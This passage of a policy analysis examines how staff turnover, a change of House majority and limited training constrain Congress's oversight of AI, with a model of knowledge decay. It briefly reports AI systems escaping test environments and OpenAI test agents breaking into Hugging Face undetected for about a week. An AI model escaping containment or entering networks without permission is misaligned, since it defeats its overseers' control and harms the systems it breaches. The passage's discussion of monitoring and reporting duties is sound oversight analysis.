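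Standing committees provided less continuity than they might have. The health subcommittee's successors had the history, but Congress had the armed services committees choose most of the new commission's members and receive its report. There was more continuity at NIH, where the guidelines stayed in use and the advisory committee took up new questions while keeping records of why it had changed its rules. Zimmerman's memo also survives in the National Library of Medicine, which is part of NIH.

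Congress has faced several of the same biotechnology problems again. OTA studied foreign competition in biotechnology in 1984, and the commission studied it again, with China replacing Japan as the main competitor. The White House had already tried a coordinating committee, and the complaints about it are worth reading before Congress creates another such office. The question raised earlier about section 361, whether an existing statute can cover a new technology, has also returned. In January 2026 the commission wrote that American regulation was "built on laws that predate biotechnology", according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

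Not all of this is forgetting. China's position in 2025 would have needed a new study even if everyone had remembered Japan's in 1984, and most of the technical detail from 1977 is obsolete. Zimmerman's reasoning about definitions, inspections and local rules has aged better than the science. It is also unclear how much the commission's staff knew about the earlier dispute, since they may have read the old reports without citing them.

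The two efforts also had different aims. In 1977 Congress was trying to prevent laboratory accidents, while the commission mainly wanted American industry to grow faster than China's. Even a committee that had kept all its knowledge of recombinant DNA would have been only partly prepared for the second task.

The comparison with AI is even looser. NIH paid for much of the early genetic research, so it could enforce safety rules without a new law, and Congress's failure to pass one mattered less. Companies pay for the most advanced AI models, so no federal agency can enforce rules on them by withholding grants. Congress also had about two years between the first genetic research guidelines and the proposals to loosen them, which was long enough to hold hearings, draft several bills and start again. AI developers now release several generations of models in that time.

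## How well can Congress oversee AI while its staff turns over?

At the end of 2026, Congress has a handful of members who have worked on artificial intelligence for several years and very few aides who work only on AI. In October, Irwin could find no House member whose own staff included such an aide, and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas was recruiting what looked like the first. Committee staff hold most of the remaining knowledge, and many of them will lose their jobs when Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

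### Who covers AI now

Moran told Irwin that every other office has someone who handles AI when it comes up, alongside several other subjects. Moran's new fellow will work with the legislative aide who already covers AI. Moran may need the help more than some members because he sits on none of the committees that handle the main AI bills. He serves on Ethics, the select committee on China, and Ways and Means, which writes tax law. The China committee has technology staff but can't send bills to the floor, and it will continue into 2027 only if the new House votes to re-create it.

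In a typical office, the aide who covers AI takes briefings from committee staff and adapts them to what the member wants. Nobody publishes a count of the committee staff who know AI well, but Irwin describes them as few. Fellows add to their number for about a year, and most then leave Congress.

Aides without a committee expert to call often start from almost nothing. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that people on the Hill keep bringing him the same problem, which he paraphrased as "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI."

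### What the change of majority does

If the usual two-to-one split holds, Republicans will have about half as many committee posts in January as they have now. A Republican aide who specialises in AI can stay only if the committee's minority assigns one of its remaining posts to the subject. Democratic aides who already cover AI will probably keep their jobs and have more influence, so the committees will keep some expertise, but they will have to fill many new posts at once.

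House Democrats are mostly looking for investigators. The day after the election, ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here's what they plan to investigate* (2026) quoted the top Democrat on the Oversight Committee saying "Lawyer up". *Now hiring* (Macagnone, 2026) reports that the major committees need dozens of lawyers and other aides to investigate the Trump administration. National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose of legislative and investigative efforts* (2026) reports that the Democrats also plan to impeach Cabinet members and reverse regulatory changes. AI oversight will have to compete with this work for staff.

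A few AI specialists would cost little. Two technologists at the median salary of a committee professional would cost about $259,000, or 2 percent of the $12.9 million the House spent on its Oversight Committee in 2025. The House spent $13.1 million on Judiciary that year. The new House has not settled committee budgets or who will have the power to issue subpoenas. Lenhart points out that Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, listed many priorities in his letter to colleagues but no plan to rebuild Congress's own capacity.

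Committees also have little time. The House antitrust investigation of the big technology companies took 16 months. If a committee hired its specialists by April 2027 and began an AI investigation of the same length that month, it would finish in August 2028, about three months before the next election. James Melendres, a lawyer who advises companies on such inquiries, told Macagnone that he expects Democrats to move quickly for this reason and to make private companies a high priority.

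### What staff can do with AI themselves

Staff can now use AI to make up for some of what their offices don't know. How much it helps depends on the tools and rules, which differ between the chambers. The table draws on *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer; Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026); and the testimony and newsletter of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff.

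| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbots, August 2026 | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| AI agents approved, spring 2026 | None | None |
| New tools | Reviews often take more than a year | About 40 tools under assessment in April 2026 |

An AI agent is a program that carries out a whole task by itself, such as researching a subject across dozens of sources and writing a memo. According to POPVOX Foundation's *Keeping Pace*, Defense Department staff built more than 103,000 agents in five weeks, when neither chamber of Congress had approved one for its own use. A committee overseeing the department's use of agents would therefore have had little official experience with them.

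The Senate is further behind. It approved its first chatbots for official Senate data in March 2026. Its version of Copilot does not search email, shared folders or internal drives on its own, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. It works only with what an aide types or pastes in. A new aide who wants to ask it what the office told an agency two years ago must first find the file, which is hard when the person who wrote it has left.

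Congress also seems to have missed early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain essential software. As far as POPVOX Foundation knew, the executive branch had access but Congress did not.

The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and by August about half were in use, enough for roughly one in three House staff. One subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. An aide with no background in a subject can get a reasonable list of questions this way in a few minutes, which is better than having none. But the tools still sometimes cite bills that don't exist, and an aide who knows nothing about the subject is least able to notice.

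AI also creates a conflict of interest that Congress didn't face with earlier technologies. Staff didn't use Genentech's products to prepare hearings on recombinant DNA, but a committee that asks ChatGPT for questions to put to OpenAI is using the company's product to examine the company. Comparing answers from several companies' models would reduce the risk of bias, but all the approved tools come from companies that AI legislation would affect.

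AI could help most with turnover by recording what staff know before they leave. One Republican aide put years of contacts and text messages into his personal Claude account, which now maintains a database of every reporter he has dealt with, what he pitched and how it went. Offices lose this kind of knowledge when aides leave, and his office will probably lose the database too, because the account is his own.

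The acting Librarian of Congress asked for $5.4 million for a system that would let the Congressional Research Service train models on confidential congressional data, and said the service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson (2026) of POPVOX Foundation objected in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that no AI system can meet that standard, so the money would buy a system nobody used. She notes that after the service spent years testing AI on bill summaries, thousands of bills still lack one. The librarian's standard makes more sense for advice to members than for summaries, which an analyst can check against the bill.

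### Training, and who provides it

Staff received AI tools and rules for using them, but little training. Most of the staff who spoke to the Post said they didn't know their chamber's rules on AI. House guidance forbids staff to enter sensitive information about constituents into AI tools, make personnel decisions with them or let them finalise legislation. No one the Post asked knew of anyone punished for breaking a rule. In every session Wilson has taught on Capitol Hill, staff have told her that they feel behind. She told Kevin Kosar of AEI, a think tank, on its podcast that the technology offices had avoided telling members' offices how to use the tools because they wanted members to decide.

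The House has an AI Center of Excellence, but as of March 2026 it had no staff or money of its own. Microsoft delivers the House's Copilot training, which began in February. Wilson asked Congress for $1 million for a six-person office that would train staff in members' offices and committees. Her group already does some of this work with money from philanthropists, so she knows the need firsthand, but she is also arguing for her own idea.

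Most of this training teaches staff to use AI. The best-known course on overseeing it is Stanford University's three-day boot camp for congressional staff. The programme for Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), held from 10 to 12 August, lists 15 sessions, or about 15 hours, on subjects from data and chips to robotics, health care, energy and the law. Governance, agents and ways to reduce the risks of AI systems got one hour each. An aide could usefully learn what an agent is and whom to call about it, but nobody could learn to judge a company's safety tests in an hour.

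Company leaders also took part. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, spoke at the main dinner, and John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined the closing discussion. The programme also included independent critics such as Deborah Raji, who warned in 2023 about outside funders' influence on AI fellows. Stanford has an interest too, since the conveners argued in their welcome note for sustained investment in academic research.

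### What the companies spend

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, more than a quarter of what House committees other than Appropriations received that fiscal year for all their work. The comparison overstates the spending on AI, because Meta and Google account for most of the total and also lobby on taxes, privacy, antitrust and many other issues.

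The money matters most when it pays for explaining the technology to Congress. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap left by Congress's lack of technical knowledge and inevitably suit the companies. Even an accurate briefing can mislead. Hammond cites Nvidia, which employs plenty of people who understand chips but earns its money from selling them, so its advice leans against export controls. An aide who knows the subject can use the facts in such a briefing without accepting its conclusion.

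Companies and their allies don't always lobby against regulation. Two days after the election, Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that Chamber of Progress, an industry-backed group, wanted federal standards. Staff knowledge matters more when an industry supports standards than when it opposes a bill outright, because the argument moves to the wording, such as which tests count and who runs them, and a generalist aide may not see which version would change nothing.

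### What remains of the commission and the task force

Congress has made two concentrated attempts to learn about AI. The defence act that created the cybersecurity commission in 2018 also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in March 2021 and closed that October. Eric Schmidt, who later joined the biotechnology commission, chaired it. None of its 15 members was a sitting legislator, so unlike the cybersecurity commission, it left no member of Congress with a personal stake in its recommendations. Schmidt then founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and the commission's staff director, Yll Bajraktari, went to run it.

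The commission backed a National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers shared access to the computing power and data that companies keep for themselves. A federal task force planned the resource in 2021 and 2022. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who now helps convene the boot camp. In 2023 Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish the resource in law. She retired in January 2025, and two of her original partners on the bill, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Don Beyer, reintroduced it that year.

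Obernolte and Beyer had also served on the second effort, the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Party leaders set it up in February 2024 with 12 members from each party, and Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu led it. It published 89 recommendations in December and ended with that Congress a few weeks later.

Members of the task force have kept working together. In September 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their systems had escaped test environments, ten representatives wrote to the House leaders to demand action on AI bills. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) lists the signatories. Six of the ten had served on the task force, including Beyer, who led the letter, Obernolte and Lieu. So had three of the five sponsors of H.R. 10946, the bill for a new technology office.

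Several bills have come out of the same group. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, nearly 270 pages of rules for the most advanced models. Moran, who was not on the task force, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act at the end of June. In July he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would make leading companies keep the ability to shut down their models. Sara Jacobs, another task force member, has since floated a bill with Beyer that combines parts of those two bills, and Moran told Irwin he was looking at it. Bills that have not passed will lapse in early January, but a sponsor who returns can reintroduce the same text that week.

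This is a better record than biotechnology left in the 1970s, but it depends heavily on members staying, and many are leaving. By mid-April, according to Brookings, three committee chairs and 18 subcommittee chairs had announced that they would not return to the House. All are Republicans who would have lost those posts in January anyway, but their departure leaves the new minority with fewer senior members who remember how the last Congress handled a subject. Retiring Republicans had served an average of five terms, compared with about eight for retiring members of past majorities, so the House is also losing people who might have worked on a subject for another decade.

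### Facts that expire and skills that last

Between 7 and 24 April 2026, Anthropic announced three products, OpenAI released two and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model. One of Anthropic's products, Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious flaws across all the major operating systems and web browsers. An aide who had written a briefing in March on what AI could do in cybersecurity would have had to rewrite it in April. By late July the aide would have had to rewrite it again, because OpenAI had disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

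Cybersecurity also changes quickly, but the main idea of the 2015 information-sharing law was still usable ten years later. In AI, the basic facts a legislator might put in a bill, such as which systems are dangerous and how much computing power they need, can change while the bill is in committee.

Much of what an overseer needs to know stays useful as models change. For example, OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in for roughly a week, according to the September letter. An experienced overseer would ask how the company found out, what its monitoring should have caught, who decided to connect the test to the internet, and which other tests used the same set-up. These questions would apply to any model, and an accountant could have asked similar ones about a bank.

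The same goes for reading an evaluation, the report of a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. The test may be useless within a year, but the reader always needs to know who ran it, whether they tested the version that customers use, how hard they tried to make the model fail, and what result would have stopped the release. Someone who has read ten such reports will notice when any of this information is missing.

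Writing a reporting duty is a third such skill. If a law covers only models above a set size, Congress will have to update the figure as developers learn to make smaller models more capable. A duty tied to an event, such as an AI system entering a computer network without permission, needs less updating. Congress did this for cyberattacks in 2022, when it required operators of essential services to report a serious attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. Copying that clause for AI would leave a gap, because a company that hasn't noticed a break-in has nothing to report. The 2026 Hugging Face incident suggests that companies would also need a duty to watch their tests. Staff need some knowledge of both the law and the incident to see this.

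### A rough calculation

The following model separates two ways of losing knowledge. Suppose a share *q* of an office's staff leaves each year, and a share *s* of everyone's technical knowledge goes out of date each year. After *t* years the office can still use

K = [(1 − q)(1 − s)]^t

of the knowledge it began with. For *q* the model uses 18.5 percent, the average turnover rate Burgat found in House members' offices. No one has measured *s* for AI, and the 30 percent used here is an assumption. After one year the office has 0.815 × 0.70, or 57 percent, of what it knew. After two years it has 33 percent. Half the knowledge is gone in about 15 months, compared with 3.4 years if people left but nothing went out of date.

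The second column of results applies the same formula to slower-changing knowledge, such as how to question a company or draft a reporting requirement, on the assumption that only 5 percent of it goes out of date each year.

| After two years | Technical facts (30% stale a year) | Oversight skills (5% stale a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Current turnover | 33% | 60% |
| Half as many departures | 40% | 74% |
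| Half as much staleness | 48% | 63% |
| Both | 60% | 78% |

For technical facts, keeping staff up to date helps more than retaining them, while for oversight skills nearly all the gain comes from retention. If the assumptions are roughly right, an office shouldn't expect a pay rise to keep its knowledge of AI current or a boot camp to make up for lost experience. Halving the higher of the two rates, staff turnover or the expiry of knowledge, always helps more, so the result for facts holds as long as more than 18.5 percent of them expire each year.

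The model leaves out the knowledge that new staff bring, and someone fresh from an AI company may know more than the person who left. It also leaves out learning on the job. Old technical knowledge makes new facts easier to learn, so an expert whose facts are half out of date still has an advantage over a beginner. Aides who move to another congressional office take their knowledge with them, and it may still be useful to Congress. The 33 percent is therefore too low as a measure of what an office knows after two years, because it includes only what remains of the office's original knowledge.

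Other omissions make the estimate too high. The formula treats knowledge as spread evenly among the staff, but when the subject is AI, one or two people usually have it. If a committee has a single AI specialist with the average chance of leaving, then after two years there is a 66 percent chance that the specialist is still there, with about half of the original facts still current, and a 34 percent chance that the committee has no specialist. The average is the same 33 percent, but any one committee has either about half of its original knowledge or none.

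The model also leaves out elections. The House Energy and Commerce Committee kept only 44 percent of its staff between 2009 and 2011, when its majority changed, as it is about to again. If 30 percent of the committee's technical knowledge also went stale each year, 22 percent of it would be left after two years.

### Would more knowledge make a difference?

There is a serious case that better-informed staff would not have helped Congress pass AI laws. By September 2026 Congress had dozens of bipartisan AI bills and members who understood them. A letter from ten representatives reached House leaders just before the recess for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson then sent the House home a day early. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. President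 Trump, who would have had to sign any bill, called the fears about AI a "hoax", then signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives two weeks later.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 also fits this view. It was the only one of the AI bills that the law firm Steptoe (2026) was tracking in January that had passed. It bans sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Hardly anyone in either party wanted to defend the practice, and members could vote for the ban without understanding how an AI model works. Steptoe's list is selective and may not count the AI provisions in defence acts, but those provisions passed as part of bills that Congress treats as essential.

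Congress can make its support agencies any size it likes, Kosar told Transformer, but doesn't seem to want to expand them. Voters often think Congress has too many staff, so few members will argue for more. If that is right, the shortage of expertise partly results from weak political will, and a report on how to fix it will go unread for the same reason the AI bills did.

Max Moran (the American Prospect writer, not the congressman) takes the opposite side in an article headlined with a call for Congress to "Staff Up". The two positions are easier to reconcile if laws and investigations are considered separately. A law needs both chambers and usually the president, so one determined opponent in the right place can stop it, as Rand Paul did with the long renewal of the cybersecurity law. A committee investigation needs only the committee. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to demand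 documents from AI companies and agencies without asking the Senate or the White House. There is Republican interest too, as Senator Josh Hawley is already leading an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Congress has the will for this kind of oversight but is short of people who can understand what the companies send back. Without them, according to Lenhart, the result is a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for short video clips.

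Staff knowledge also helps Congress legislate when the politics suddenly changes. The cybersecurity commission got 22 provisions into one defence act partly because its drafts were ready when committees needed text. Moran's reporting bill predated OpenAI's disclosure by about a month, and Irwin describes it as the only bill that would have forced the company to reveal the attack. It didn't pass, but members who wanted to respond that summer had a text to work from. An office that waits until after an incident to hire its first AI aide will still be recruiting when the next recess begins.
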